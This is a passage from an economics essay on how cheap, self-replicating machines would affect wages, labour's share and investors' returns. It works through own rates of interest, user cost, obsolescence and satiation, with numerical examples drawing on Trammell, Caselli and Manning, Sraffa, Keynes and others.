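In the second economy in the table, output of machines grows by 18 per cent a year and consumption by 2 per cent, so the overall growth rate depends on how statisticians combine the two. They used to value every year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. If consumption is 80 per cent of spending in the base year and investment is 20 per cent, measured growth rises from about 5 per cent at the start to 15 per cent after twenty years. It rises even though neither sector has sped up, because the index still values the much larger output of new machines at the high prices of twenty years earlier. A different base year would give a different growth rate.

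The United States replaced this method in 1996 with chain-weighting, which updates the prices every year and links the annual growth rates. In effect, each sector's growth counts in proportion to its current share of spending. If machine prices fall as fast as the number bought rises, investment stays at 20 per cent of spending and chained growth stays at about 5 per cent.

Chain-weighting gives GDP growth of about 11 per cent a year in the second economy. Rebelo measures income in consumption goods, which gives growth of 2 per cent for the same economy. Both figures are correct, but an investor could not tell from GDP growth alone that the consumption return was 4 per cent.

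American data show a milder version of this divergence. Fisher reports that private investment, including durable consumer goods such as cars, rose from 22 per cent of GDP in 1958 to 24 per cent in 1998 in current dollars, and from 16 to 26 per cent in inflation-adjusted dollars. People were spending about the same fraction of income on these goods but getting far more of them.

### What cheaper capital does for wages

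In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) use prices to study how new technology affects workers. They conclude that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that average wages will rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumption goods.

The argument assumes that competition drives profit to zero, so the price of a good equals the cost of the labour and capital that go into it. Suppose one unit of output sells for 1 and takes 0.6 hours of work at a wage of 1 and four units of capital at a rental price of 0.10 each, which covers interest of 4 per cent and wear of 6 per cent. The cost is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A new technique then halves the labour to 0.3 hours but needs five units of capital. At the old wage it costs only 0.8, so firms that adopt it make a profit. They expand and compete for workers, which raises the wage until it reaches 1.67 and the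 profit is gone. The hourly wage has risen by two thirds, even though labour's share of costs has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent.

Workers receive the whole gain here because labour is the only input in fixed supply. Savers will provide any amount of capital at 4 per cent interest, so capital cannot earn more than that for long. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the economist Herbert Simon published a one-good version of the core of this argument in a 1965 book.

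With many goods, the price of capital can change relative to consumption, and the gain from new technology may go partly to the owners of machines. An earlier version of the paper, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), traces who receives the extra output. Suppose someone owns 100 machines, each worth ten baskets of consumption goods. At 5 per cent interest, the machines provide 50 baskets a year after maintenance and replacement. If the price of a machine drops to eight baskets, they provide only 40. Income from existing machines has fallen, so the gain from the new technology must go to workers. The owners of any additional machines receive only what those machines add to output, which takes nothing from workers. Labour's share can still fall, because the number of machines may grow by more than their price has dropped.

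The owner in this example still earns 5 per cent, because the income and the value of the machines have both fallen by a fifth. A new buyer would earn the same percentage. Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate, so we cannot infer from their result whether returns on capital will be high or low. They also compare economies that have settled at different levels of technology. The rental price in their model covers interest and wear but no expected fall in the machine's price, which would be a large part of the cost of owning a robot in Trammell's scenario.

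The wage result also depends on a constant interest rate. In the example with the new technique, a rise in the interest rate from 4 to 8 per cent would increase the cost of capital from 0.5 to 0.7 and push the wage back to 1. Any further rise would leave workers worse off than before the invention. Caselli and Manning think this is unlikely because they see no particular reason why new technology would make people less patient. But the economist Ben Moll, commenting on the Digitopoly post, wrote that his project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo overturns the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic. If investors provide more capital only at a higher return, they receive some of the gain from automation.

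Average wages can also fall if capital goods become more expensive. In the online appendix to the published version of *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning construct an economy in which one group of workers makes machines and another makes consumption goods. A new technology makes machines more useful for producing consumption goods but no easier to build. The number of machine builders is fixed, so the supply of machines cannot respond. The price of machines rises, and their owners may gain more than the economy as a whole, leaving workers with less. The jump in memory-chip prices in 2025 and 2026 resembles this case, but new factories could end that shortage within a few years, whereas the model describes a permanent change.

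Caselli and Manning prove that even when investment goods become more expensive, at least one type of worker must earn a higher real wage, and that all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations. Other scarce inputs would weaken these results. If robots required a rare mineral, for example, its owners could take the benefit instead. The results also do not cover full automation. If robots became identical to people, labour would no longer be in fixed supply, and Caselli and Manning say that wages and the prices of all goods would eventually fall to zero. They add that the economy could not reach that point instantly, and that studying the transition would require a different model.

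### Do models of automation hide the price of capital?

Trammell argues in the Forethought essay that standard models underestimate the chance of a high labour share because they lump consumption and capital together as "output". In such models, labour keeps a high share only if it remains a bottleneck in producing everything, capital goods included. Trammell finds this implausible for capital goods, since few people care whether a human helped to make a robot's gearbox. A labour bottleneck in robot factories would also slow the growth in the number of robots, which would slow the fall in their value that could keep labour's share high.

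The criticism applies to any model that assumes a single output, so that one unit of forgone consumption always buys one unit of capital. Trammell lists six works in which sufficiently advanced automation drives labour's share towards zero: Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), Aghion and colleagues (2019), Caselli and Manning (2019), Nordhaus (2021), Moll and colleagues (2022), and Jones and Liu (2024). He describes the single-output assumption in general terms and does not check whether each of the six makes it.

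Caselli and Manning do not fit the description, because their consumption and investment goods have separate cost functions and prices, and their main result depends on how those prices move relative to each other. Separate prices are therefore not enough to protect workers from full automation. Trammell's proposed alternative has the same structure as Rebelo's model, in which capital reproduces itself and labour is needed only to produce consumption goods, but it lets people become satiated with what machines provide. Economists have thus had a suitable framework since at least 1990, though models of automation have often not used it.

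A related criticism in the Forethought essay does apply to Caselli and Manning. To combine many consumption goods into one, economists usually assume that people spend the same fraction of their budget on each good however rich they become. Caselli and Manning say they make this assumption largely to keep their model tractable. The assumption rules out the shift in spending that Imas's case for a high labour share depends on.

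Trammell discusses a model by Hubmer (2023) that allows for both a falling price of capital and changing spending patterns. Hubmer found that capital goods had become cheaper in the United States and that richer people spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share fell even though both forces could have supported it. Hubmer attributes the fall to technology that kept creating new uses for capital.

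## Three measures of the return on a machine

A machine's owner can express a year's return in three ways, and the three percentages can differ enormously for the same machine.

The rental yield is a year's rent divided by the purchase price. It leaves out wear and falling prices, so an owner can collect a high yield and still lose money. The own rate of return is measured in machines. If an owner starts the year with 100 robots, spends the rent on more of them and ends it with the equivalent of 120 new ones, the own rate is 20 per cent. The consumption return compares the consumption goods the owner gave up to buy the machine with those that the rent and the resale value will buy a year later.

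### Converting robots into consumption

The own rate and the consumption return differ only because the relative price of the machine changes:

1 + consumption return = (1 + own rate) × (next year's relative price ÷ this year's relative price)

Suppose a robot is worth 200 baskets of consumption goods and the own rate is 50 per cent, so one robot becomes 1.5 robots by next year. If a robot is then worth only 140 baskets, the 1.5 robots are worth 210 baskets, and the consumption return is 5 per cent. Subtracting the 30 per cent price fall from the own rate would give 20 per cent, four times the correct figure, because subtraction is accurate only for small changes or for rates that compound continuously.

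In Trammell's example, one robot becomes 100 robots in a year. That is an interest rate in robots of 9,900 per cent, which he rounded to 10,000 per cent in the conversation with Patel. For a consumption return of 2 per cent, 100 robots next year must be worth 1.02 times as much as one robot today. The price of a robot therefore has to fall to 1.02 per cent of its starting level, a drop of just under 99 per cent.

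At this speed, small differences in the price fall change the return a great deal. If the price falls by 98.7 per cent, the return is 30 per cent, the figure Patel had in mind. A fall of 99 per cent gives a return of zero, and a fall of 99.5 per cent loses the investor half their money.

### Where own rates come from

The conversion formula is much older than the debate about robots. *How to Think about Own Rates of Interest, Version 2.0*, a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, traces it to an 1896 monograph by the American economist Irving Fisher. The post also quotes a later book in which Fisher wrote that there are as many interest rates measured in goods as there are goods whose values diverge from one another.

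The idea became famous through a dispute about banking. Friedrich Hayek had blamed booms and slumps on banks that lend at less than the "natural" rate of interest, the rate that would hold if money did not disturb the economy. Sraffa (1932), in *Dr. Hayek on Money and Capital*, replied that an economy without money might have as many natural rates as commodities. His example was a trader who borrows money to buy cotton.

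In a hypothetical example, cotton costs £10 a bale today and £9.50 for delivery in a year, and money can be lent at 5 per cent. Someone with 100 bales could sell them for £1,000, lend the money, and use the £1,050 repaid a year later to buy about 110.5 bales. The cotton rate of interest is therefore about 10.5 per cent, which is higher than the money rate because cotton is getting cheaper.

Keynes illustrated the idea in chapter 17 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* with an example in which the price rises. Wheat for delivery in a year costs 7 per cent more than wheat today, and money again earns 5 per cent. The owner of 100 quarters of wheat (an old measure of grain) can exchange them for only 98 quarters next year, so the wheat rate is minus 2 per cent.

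Sraffa regarded such differences as temporary. Kurz (2015) explains in *Capital Theory, Crises, and Business Cycles* that in Sraffa's equilibrium each good costs the same today as for future delivery, so all the own rates are equal. The rates diverge when demand shifts and become equal again once supply has caught up. In Rebelo's growth model, by contrast, machines become cheaper forever, so their own rate permanently exceeds the consumption return.

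Keynes said that an asset's own rate is its yield, minus the cost of keeping it, plus the value of the convenience of being able to sell it easily. Adding the expected change in the asset's price gives the return in money, and investors buy and sell until that return is the same for every asset. A robot whose price is expected to fall sharply must therefore have a very high own rate to match the return on a government bond.

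Keynes also pointed out that changing the unit changes the returns on all assets equally, so their ranking stays the same. An investor choosing between robots and bonds will make the same choice whether returns are measured in dollars, wheat or robots. The unit matters when the investor is choosing between investing and consuming more now, and returns then have to be measured in the basket of goods that the investor wants to consume.

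Sraffa disliked how Keynes used the concept. Kurz reports that Sraffa, in notes in his own copy of *The General Theory*, accused Keynes of using two contradictory definitions. One compares today's price with the price for future delivery, and the other combines yield, keeping costs and convenience. In *An issue with own rates*, Grieve (2013) thinks Sraffa objected to the terminology, not the substance of the theory. For a robot whose rent just covers its costs, the two definitions give the same number, as the next example shows.

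### The rent that breaks even

User cost, the rent at which an owner breaks even, follows from the accounts of someone who buys a machine, rents it out for a year and then resells it. Diewert (2005), in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes*, derives it in this way. If the user pays the rent at the end of the year,

user cost = P(1 + r) − (1 − δ)P′

where P is today's price of a new machine, P′ is next year's price of an identical new one, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate of physical wear.

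Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and consumer prices do not change, so that dollars measure consumption. The interest rate is 4 per cent a year, a tenth of the robot wears out each year, and everyone expects the price of new robots to fall by 30 per cent over the next year. A buyer could have lent the $100,000 and received $104,000 after a year. The buyer will instead have nine tenths of a robot, worth $63,000 because a new one will cost $70,000. The year's rent must therefore be $41,000 for the buyer to do as well as by lending.

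Of that rent, $4,000 covers interest, $30,000 covers the fall in price, and the remaining $7,000 covers wear. Wear takes $7,000 rather than $10,000 because the worn-out tenth of a robot has become cheaper to replace.

The rental yield is thus 41 per cent, although the owner earns a consumption return of only 4 per cent. If the owner spends the $41,000 on new robots at $70,000 each, it buys 0.59 of a robot. Adding the remaining 0.9 gives 1.49 robots, so the own rate is 49 per cent. Sraffa's method gives the same answer, since $104,000 also buys 1.49 robots at next year's price.

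The next table changes only the expected fall in price.

| Expected fall in the price of a new robot | Break-even rental yield | Own rate | Consumption return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| 30% | 41% | 49% | 4% |
| 60% | 68% | 160% | 4% |
| 99% | 103% | 10,300% | 4% |

In the last row, a year's rent is more than the purchase price. A robot that loses 99 per cent of its price in a year is barely a durable good, and its user has to pay for nearly all of it within that year. Diewert gives an even more extreme case, a machine that never wears out but will be worthless next year because of a new invention. Its owner must still recover the whole price within the year.

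Rents this high are possible if robots build robots. A robot that builds 99 others in a year produces output worth 99 per cent of its own purchase price, even after robot prices have fallen by 99 per cent. A robot that can only wash dishes would have to earn the same rent from people who pay for dishwashing.

According to Diewert, the French economist Léon Walras had a user-cost formula in 1874 that included interest and depreciation but not the change in the machine's price. Zvi Griliches described this price change in words in 1963 and called it obsolescence. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson made user cost part of a theory of investment in 1967. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, an online exposition, includes the price change in its basic equation, then assumes constant prices to simplify the algebra. This assumption causes little error for many machines, but for the robot in the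 example it would put the break-even rent at $14,000, about a third of the correct figure.

### Expected and unexpected price falls

Rents cover an expected fall in price because investors put off buying until rents are high enough. If buyers foresee that robots will lose 30 per cent of their price, few will buy at a rent of $14,000. Robots then stay scarce, and users bid the rent up to $41,000. At that rent, buyers earn the same 4 per cent return as other investors.

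Now suppose that buyers expected the price of new robots to fall by 30 per cent and agreed a rent of $41,000, but the price falls by 60 per cent. A new robot costs $40,000 at the end of the year, so the worn one is worth $36,000. With the rent, the owner has $77,000 left from an investment of $100,000, a return of minus 23 per cent. An owner who had borrowed $80,000 of the purchase price at 4 per cent would owe $83,200 and be insolvent.

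If everyone had foreseen the 60 per cent fall, the rent would have been $68,000 and the owner would have earned 4 per cent. Robot prices follow the same path in both cases, so a chart of falling prices cannot show whether owners made or lost money. We would also need to know what they expected when they bought.

Only those who already owned robots bear this loss. Owners can also gain, if the price falls less than expected. If it had fallen by only 10 per cent, the first owner would have earned 22 per cent. Early buyers of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, may have had a similar windfall. Patel said in June 2026 that the H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since.

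Firms kept buying computers through decades of rapid price falls because the machines were useful enough in their first few years to pay for themselves. Trammell offered Patel a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months, a fall of 37 per cent a year. With interest at 4 per cent and no wear, a computer would need a rental yield of 41 per cent to break even, the same as the robot in the example.

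Published figures on returns often mix expected and unexpected losses, or leave one of them out. Diewert traces many conventions of national accounting to the economist A. C. Pigou, who wanted to count foreseen obsolescence as depreciation and to exclude unforeseen gains and losses from income. Under these rules, the owner who lost 23 per cent would still have an income of $4,000, because the unforeseen loss is excluded. Nobody can observe expectations directly, so Diewert estimates them by smoothing past price changes, and admits that other analysts might smooth them differently. Company profits also depend on how many years accountants assume a chip will last.

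### Does obsolescence stop accumulation?

In January 2026, Albrecht used the same breakdown of rent to challenge the forecast by Trammell and Patel that nearly all income will go to capital. Unless human work becomes completely worthless, he argued, this can happen only if the stock of capital grows without limit. People will keep adding to it only while one more machine earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting, which might take 3 to 5 per cent a year.

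Albrecht thinks rapid progress in AI has two opposing effects. It makes machines better substitutes for workers, which keeps the machines' earnings up as their number grows. But it also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return that new ones must earn. If depreciation is 30 per cent a year, most of it obsolescence, and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, machines must earn 33 per cent a year. For accumulation to continue, they would have to earn that for ever, however many existed. If their return ever fell below it, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

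Albrecht's account of the rent that owners need, which includes depreciation, is correct and matches Diewert's. The problem is that he also treats depreciation as the part of the capital stock that savers must replace every year to stop the stock from shrinking. He compares the stock to a leaky bucket. The comparison fits wear, because worn-out robots are gone, but it doesn't fit a fall in the price of new robots. When that price drops from $100,000 to $70,000, every existing robot still works, and adding another one costs less.

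Suppose that one more robot always earns $10,000 a year, no matter how many there are. Interest is 4 per cent and wear 10 per cent, as before. If the price stays at $100,000, an owner needs $14,000 a year, so nobody buys robots and accumulation stops. If the price instead falls by 30 per cent every year, the required yield jumps from 14 to 41 per cent, while a robot initially yields only 10 per cent. The required yield then stays at 41 per cent as the price keeps falling. After four years a robot costs about $24,000, and $10,000 a year is a yield of almost 42 per cent. Buying robots is now profitable, and becomes more so every year. Obsolescence delays investment for four years, but investment would never resume if the price didn't fall.

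The result is similar when robots build robots. In Rebelo's model, prices do not affect the own rate. Savers who foresee too low a return build fewer robots, which slows the fall in price. A price fall caused by accumulation can therefore slow accumulation but cannot stop it, as long as the own rate, after physical wear, exceeds the return that savers would want if their consumption were not growing, and one more robot is still worth something to somebody.

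With Albrecht's illustrative figures of 5 per cent for wear and 3 per cent for waiting, each robot has to build at least 0.08 of a new robot a year, whereas his test requires 0.33. Robots that each built 0.2 of a new robot a year would fail his test, yet their number could grow indefinitely.

Albrecht partly concedes the point. He says "robots building robots" could mean, among other things, that machines become cheaper to produce and replace, and that this lowers the hurdle. But his equations allow one unit of forgone consumption to buy at most one unit of capital, and this limit is why obsolescence looks so dangerous for accumulation. The model that Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell used to explain post-war growth has no such limit.

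Felbermayr and Licandro (2002), in *Embodied technical change in a two-sector AK model*, find that the cost of obsolescence can still slow output growth, depending on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Albrecht's stronger conclusion, that accumulation may stop, holds in several other situations.

The clearest case is when existing machines lose value but new ones do not become cheaper to build. Diewert counts this as obsolescence too, and quotes a 1917 description of machines that could make only one special article for the car or bicycle trade and became "a dead loss" when fashions changed. If a robot still costs $100,000 to build but is worth only $70,000 to its users, nobody will build another.

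Obsolescence can also remove machines from use. Firms often scrap computers that still work, because the space, power and support they need cost more than their output is worth. If better chips arrive every year and the supply of electricity is fixed, operators will unplug old chips to free up power for new ones. The old chips are lost to production just as if they had worn out, so Albrecht is right to count them as a leak, though their replacements may do far more work.

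Uncertainty also raises the return that investors require. Suppose the price of a robot is equally likely to fall by 10 or by 50 per cent. At a rent of $41,000, the owner will either gain 22 per cent or lose 14 per cent. The average is still 4 per cent, but most investors would want more than that for taking the risk, even if replacements become cheaper.

Finally, the own rate may fall if robot factories need scarce inputs that Rebelo's core of capital goods doesn't require. Accumulation will then stop once the own rate is too low to compensate people for waiting. Albrecht mentions land as a possible limit, and this part of his argument doesn't depend on obsolescence.

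## The argument from a high labour share to low returns

As long as robots can build enough new robots, a falling price won't stop people from accumulating them. Imas's claim is about what the owners get in return. It came up in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the June conversation, where nobody set out the whole argument. It needs four premises:

1. Machines can build machines without human labour.
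2. People become satiated with what machines make, so that the value of one more unit falls faster than the quantity rises.
3. Human-intrinsic goods stay limited in supply, and people go on wanting them.
4. Savers care about what they can consume, not about how many machines they own.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, state the first premise precisely as a condition they call self-replication. Robots do some of the work of making robots, alongside other machinery. The condition holds if, once that machinery is cheap enough, the robots doing this work produce more robot services than they use up. The price of a machine then cannot exceed a certain multiple of the rent it earns, so the own rate of return cannot fall below a certain level.

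The second premise requires only that the price people will pay for another unit of machine-made goods falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. It can hold even if people never stop wanting more of these goods.

The third premise is more likely to hold for nursing than for music. Ray and Mookherjee say that live music may by its nature need people, but add that a single concert's audience could grow without limit. If fans enjoyed a concert just as much however large the crowd, a fixed number of musicians could supply ever more music.

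### Trammell's two-sector model

Trammell's Forethought essay gives machines and consumption separate equations. In each period a fraction s of the K machines builds new machines, and the rest help to produce what people consume:

consumption = u((1 − s)K, L)

change in K = sAK − δK

As in Rebelo's model, each robot assigned to the task builds A new ones per period, δ is the rate of wear, and human labour, L, helps only to produce consumption. The function u describes how much people enjoy a combination of machine services and human services. Trammell's example is

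u(K, L) = 10(1 − exp(−K)) + (1 − exp(−L))

where K now counts only the machine services that people consume, and exp(−K) is 2.718 to the power −K, which shrinks towards zero as K rises.

People with this utility function do not have a strong preference for human services. Machine services alone can give them up to 10 units of utility, and human services can add at most 1. The first unit of machine services is worth ten times as much to them as the first unit of human services.

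In a competitive market, the ratio of two goods' prices equals the ratio of the values of one more unit of each, which here is 10exp(−K) to exp(−L). The table keeps human services at one unit per person and doubles machine services four times.

| Machine services per person | Price of machine services relative to human services | Labour's share of consumption spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
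| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.000003 | over 99.99% |

The first doubling cuts the relative price of machine services by 63 per cent, and the doubling from four units to eight cuts it by 98 per cent. Because the price falls by more than half with each doubling, spending on machines shrinks relative to spending on people. Labour's share tends to 100 per cent, even though nobody values human services more than before. Trammell points out that the same thing eventually happens with any function that puts an upper limit on the satisfaction machines can provide. The borderline case is a logarithmic function, where each doubling exactly halves the price and the shares never change.

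Ray and Mookherjee get the opposite result from an economy with a similar division between goods that need people and goods that don't. If customers respond to the rising price of human services by moving enough of their spending elsewhere, labour's share falls to zero. So even with fully automatic robot factories, labour's share could be high or low, depending on what people want to buy.

### Solving for the return

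The Forethought essay does not derive an interest rate. The derivation below uses the essay's set-up but is not a published result, and it needs some further assumptions. The supply of human services is fixed. Utility is separable, so having more robots does not change how much people enjoy a ballet. Everyone has the same preferences, correctly foresees prices, and discounts the future at a rate p because of impatience. Each robot can produce n new robots a year, net of wear, so n is the robots' own rate of return.

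Ballet audiences see the same number of performances every year and value the last ticket equally each time. A person will therefore give up a ticket this year only for at least 1 + p tickets next year. If investments returned more than that, people would skip the ballet now to see more of it later. But dancers cannot store this year's performances, so tickets would go unsold until their price fell enough to bring people back. The return measured in human services is therefore p.

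A robot's own return is n, so a robot can earn p in ballet tickets only if its price in tickets falls at the rate n − p. The price falls because robots become more plentiful. Let e now stand for the percentage by which the value of one more unit of machine services falls when their quantity rises by 1 per cent. Satiation means e is above 1. The number of robots has to grow at the rate (n − p)/e to bring the price down at the rate n − p.

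If the own rate is 30 per cent, impatience is 2 per cent and e is 2, all with continuous compounding, the price of a robot falls by 28 per cent a year and the number of robots grows by 14 per cent. If the 30 and 2 per cent are compounded annually instead, the price falls by 22 per cent a year and the number grows by 13 per cent.

As in Rebelo's model, savers' decisions keep the economy on this path, because they would build fewer robots if they expected a return below 2 per cent, measured in tickets.

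The 2 per cent return is compatible with a steep fall in the total value of the robots. Their number rises by 14 per cent a year while their price falls by 28 per cent, so the whole stock, measured in ballet tickets, loses 14 per cent of its value a year. Owners earn the 2 per cent they expected but choose to consume 16 per cent of their wealth each year, because they see little point in having even more machine-made goods later.

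In Trammell's own utility function, e equals the quantity of machine services each person consumes, rather than being constant. If prices fall by 28 per cent a year, consumption of machine services grows by 28 per cent a year when people have one unit each, 5.6 per cent when they have five, and 2 per cent when they have 14. Growth slows because extra machines soon become almost worthless. The function therefore produces a high labour share and a low return, but not the lasting explosion in the number of robots that Trammell described to Patel. That explosion requires e to stay only moderately above 1.

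### The return on a mixed basket

Few people spend everything on ballet and nursing. For someone who buys both kinds of goods, the return depends on how they divide their spending. If a fraction w goes on human services, then

1 + return = (1 + p)^w × (1 + n)^(1−w)

In logarithms, this is the spending-weighted average of the two returns. The next table uses ordinary annual rates, impatience of 2 per cent and an e of 2. It compares robots that have an own rate of 30 per cent with Trammell's robots, which multiply a hundredfold in a year. Real consumption growth is chain-weighted, as in official statistics.

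| Labour's share of consumption spending | Return, own rate 30% | Real consumption growth, own rate 30% | Return, hundredfold robots | Real consumption growth, hundredfold robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 5.0% | 540% | 150% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 61% | 26% |
| 99% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 7% | 2.3% |

A labour share like today's is therefore not enough to make returns collapse. At 60 per cent, the investor still earns 12 per cent on a typical basket with the slower robots, and more than quintuples their money with the faster ones. The basket return approaches the rate of impatience only if people spend nearly everything on each other's labour, and the faster machines multiply, the closer labour's share has to be to 100 per cent.

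The first column shows labour's share of consumption spending, which is higher than its share of income because owners reinvest some of what their robots earn. With the slower robots, they reinvest a little under half. If labour earned 60 per cent of income, ignoring wear, human services would make up about 73 per cent of consumption spending, and the return on the typical basket would be about 9 per cent.

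People now earn most of their wages from work that machines cannot yet do as well. In the model, all wages come from work that customers want a human to do. An economy could therefore keep a labour share of 60 per cent throughout full automation only if spending on human-intrinsic goods grew enough to replace nearly all of today's wages.

### Patel's growth objection

Standard theory supports Patel's instinct that low returns require slow growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expectations of rapid growth would raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer see less need to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. In a one-good economy with the preferences assumed here, the return equals p plus e times the growth rate of consumption.

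The same formula holds in the two-sector example if growth means real consumption growth as statisticians measure it. When labour takes 90 per cent of spending and the own rate is 30 per cent, consumption grows by 1.2 per cent. The formula gives 2 + 2 × 1.2 = 4.4 per cent, which matches the 4.5 per cent in the table apart from rounding and compounding. Low returns on the typical basket go with slow growth in measured consumption, as Patel expected.

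But the number of machines can grow very fast while measured consumption grows slowly. With the hundredfold robots and this e, the number of machines rises almost tenfold every year, but at a labour share of 99 per cent, consumption grows by only 2.3 per cent and the basket return is 7 per cent. Something in this economy does earn an enormous return, as Patel said it must, and anyone can invest in it, but they will be repaid in goods that they hardly want more of.

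Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, makes the point about measurement without discussing returns. In the paper's example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by only 1 per cent a year. People gradually shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls towards 1 per cent, although they have just as much food as they would have had without the invention and are better off. Trammell gives about a 1 in 3 chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. The human touch is only one candidate; others include natural resources and historical artefacts.

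### What happens if the assumptions fail

The return measured in human services doesn't depend on e. If people never became satiated and e were exactly 1, investors who wanted ballet tickets would still earn 2 per cent, and labour's share would stay where it started. If e were slightly below 1, spending would shift towards machine-made goods, and the return on the typical basket would rise towards 30 per cent. (With these figures e has to be above about 0.93. Otherwise people could always gain by postponing consumption further, and the example has no solution.)

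When e is above 1, satiation shifts spending towards human services, which raises labour's share and lowers the return on the typical basket towards 2 per cent. The high labour share does not itself depress returns, and low returns and a high labour share can each occur without the other. Suppose that people became satiated with machine-made goods but wanted natural beaches, which Trammell lists among the goods that stay scarce, more than human performers. A robot's return, measured in days at the beach, would be just as low, but the income would go to landowners rather than workers. In the model that Greenwood and colleagues used for post-war growth, labour can keep 70 per cent of income for ever without any decline in investors' return.

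The supply of human services per person may also change. If it grows by h per cent a year, and each 1 per cent increase lowers the value of one more unit by f per cent, the return measured in human services is p + fh. Suppose p is 2 per cent, f is 2, and people use their new wealth to work less, so that the supply shrinks by 1.5 per cent a year. The return is then 2 − 3, or minus 1 per cent. Savers would accept a loss in tickets because tickets were becoming more valuable. This is the clearest way for the model to produce a true collapse, in which investors get back less than they put in.

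Separability is a more doubtful assumption. Patel suggested in the conversation that people surrounded by robots would want human services much more than they do now. Trammell replied that they might want a performance just as much as before and only want the next robot less. If Patel is right and the value of a performance rises by 3 per cent a year, the return in tickets is again minus 1 per cent. The Forethought essay also makes the opposite case, that better machine-made entertainment could make people less keen to go to the ballet, even if tickets were free, because going takes up an evening they could spend on something else. If this lowered the value of a performance by 3 per cent a year, investors would earn 5 per cent in tickets, and labour's share would rise more slowly or fall.

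Impatience could also rise above 2 per cent. Chow and colleagues argue that fear of human extinction would raise interest rates, as expected growth would, because people save less if they may not live to spend their savings. In the example, a 3 per cent annual risk of extinction would act like extra impatience and raise the return in human services to about 5 per cent. People would build fewer robots, and robot prices would fall by 25 per cent a year rather than 28.

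### Low returns when machines still need workers

A high labour share can also accompany low returns when the first premise is false. If robot factories need workers, who are in limited supply, the own rate itself falls as machines accumulate.

Ray and Mookherjee illustrate this with an economy where a robot can do a fraction v of a person's work. Even with unlimited machinery, one person's worth of work yields only two units of robot services. If robots do that work, each unit of robot services put in yields 2v units. When v is above a half, robots can produce more robot services than they use, labour's share tends to zero, and growth continues as long as people are patient enough. When v is a half or less, nobody uses robots, and labour keeps half of all income for ever.

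In the second case, machines and consumption goods have the same production function, so their relative price never changes. Without further technical progress, people accumulate machines until the own rate falls to the rate of impatience. An investor then earns perhaps 2 per cent, whether the return is measured in machines, manufactured goods or ballet tickets. Here Patel's objection is correct on any measure, because low returns mean that the number of machines grows slowly or not at all.

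This is closer to the historical pattern that economists cite against Piketty. Albrecht calls past capital accumulation self-correcting, because returns fell fast enough to stop capital's share of income from exploding. In the June conversation, Patel said the past may be a poor guide because investors have so far needed workers to carry out their projects. In future, robots could do all the investing, and people would only consume.

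We could tell which case we were in from prices and quantities. If satiation is responsible, the number of robots grows quickly, their price falls sharply, and savers who want machine-made goods do extremely well. If a shortage of workers is responsible, there are few new robots, their price may hardly move, and savers do badly whatever they want to buy. The distinction also matters for policy, because inventing a robot that could replace the remaining factory workers would raise returns in the second case but not in the first.

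### Marx's falling rate of profit

The idea that automation might ruin capitalists is much older than AI. Karl Marx argued that profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their wages. The rate of profit is s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machinery and materials, and v is spending on wages. If a firm spends £50 on machinery and £50 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of £50, its rate of profit is 50 per cent. If it instead spends £90 on machinery and £10 on wages, and each pound of wages still yields a pound of surplus, the rate drops to 10 per cent, and with no workers it would be zero.

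The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, applies this to AI. Each capitalist gains by automating before the others do, but once they have all automated, they have removed the source of their profits. Milanovic thinks a second sector, with many workers and little machinery, could sustain profits. As machines take over some work, people may want more of what good teachers, nurses, cooks and athletes provide.

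Marx also held that competition equalises profit rates between industries, so the automated firms would receive part of the surplus from the human sector. Suppose the automated sector has £900 of machinery and no workers, while the human sector has £100 of equipment, pays £500 in wages and produces a surplus of £500. The overall rate of profit is £500 divided by the total capital of £1,500, or 33 per cent. The automated firms therefore receive £300 of profit on their £900 of machinery.

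Milanovic and Imas both imagine a flourishing human sector but draw opposite conclusions about capital. In Milanovic's account, a large human sector keeps profits up, and profits vanish if machines take over the whole economy. In Imas's scenario, returns are low when people spend most of their money on human services. The mechanisms have little in common. Marx's argument relies on the theory that only labour creates surplus value, and does not depend on machines getting cheaper relative to other goods. In Trammell's model, machines produce valuable things without any workers, and returns are low only because people want human services more than additional machine-made goods.

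Milanovic also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value. He argues that if nobody earned wages, it is unclear who would buy what the machines produced, so profits would still fall to zero. This is less convincing, because the machines' owners could buy it too. Imas said in the June conversation that output would shrink only if the rich reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and did not invest the rest of their income, which he considers very unlikely.

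### What low returns would do to the concentration of wealth

If the own rate on machine-made goods is 30 per cent a year and impatience is 2 per cent, a fortune left untouched for twenty years will buy 190 times as many machine-made goods as at the start, but only 1.5 times as many hours of nursing.

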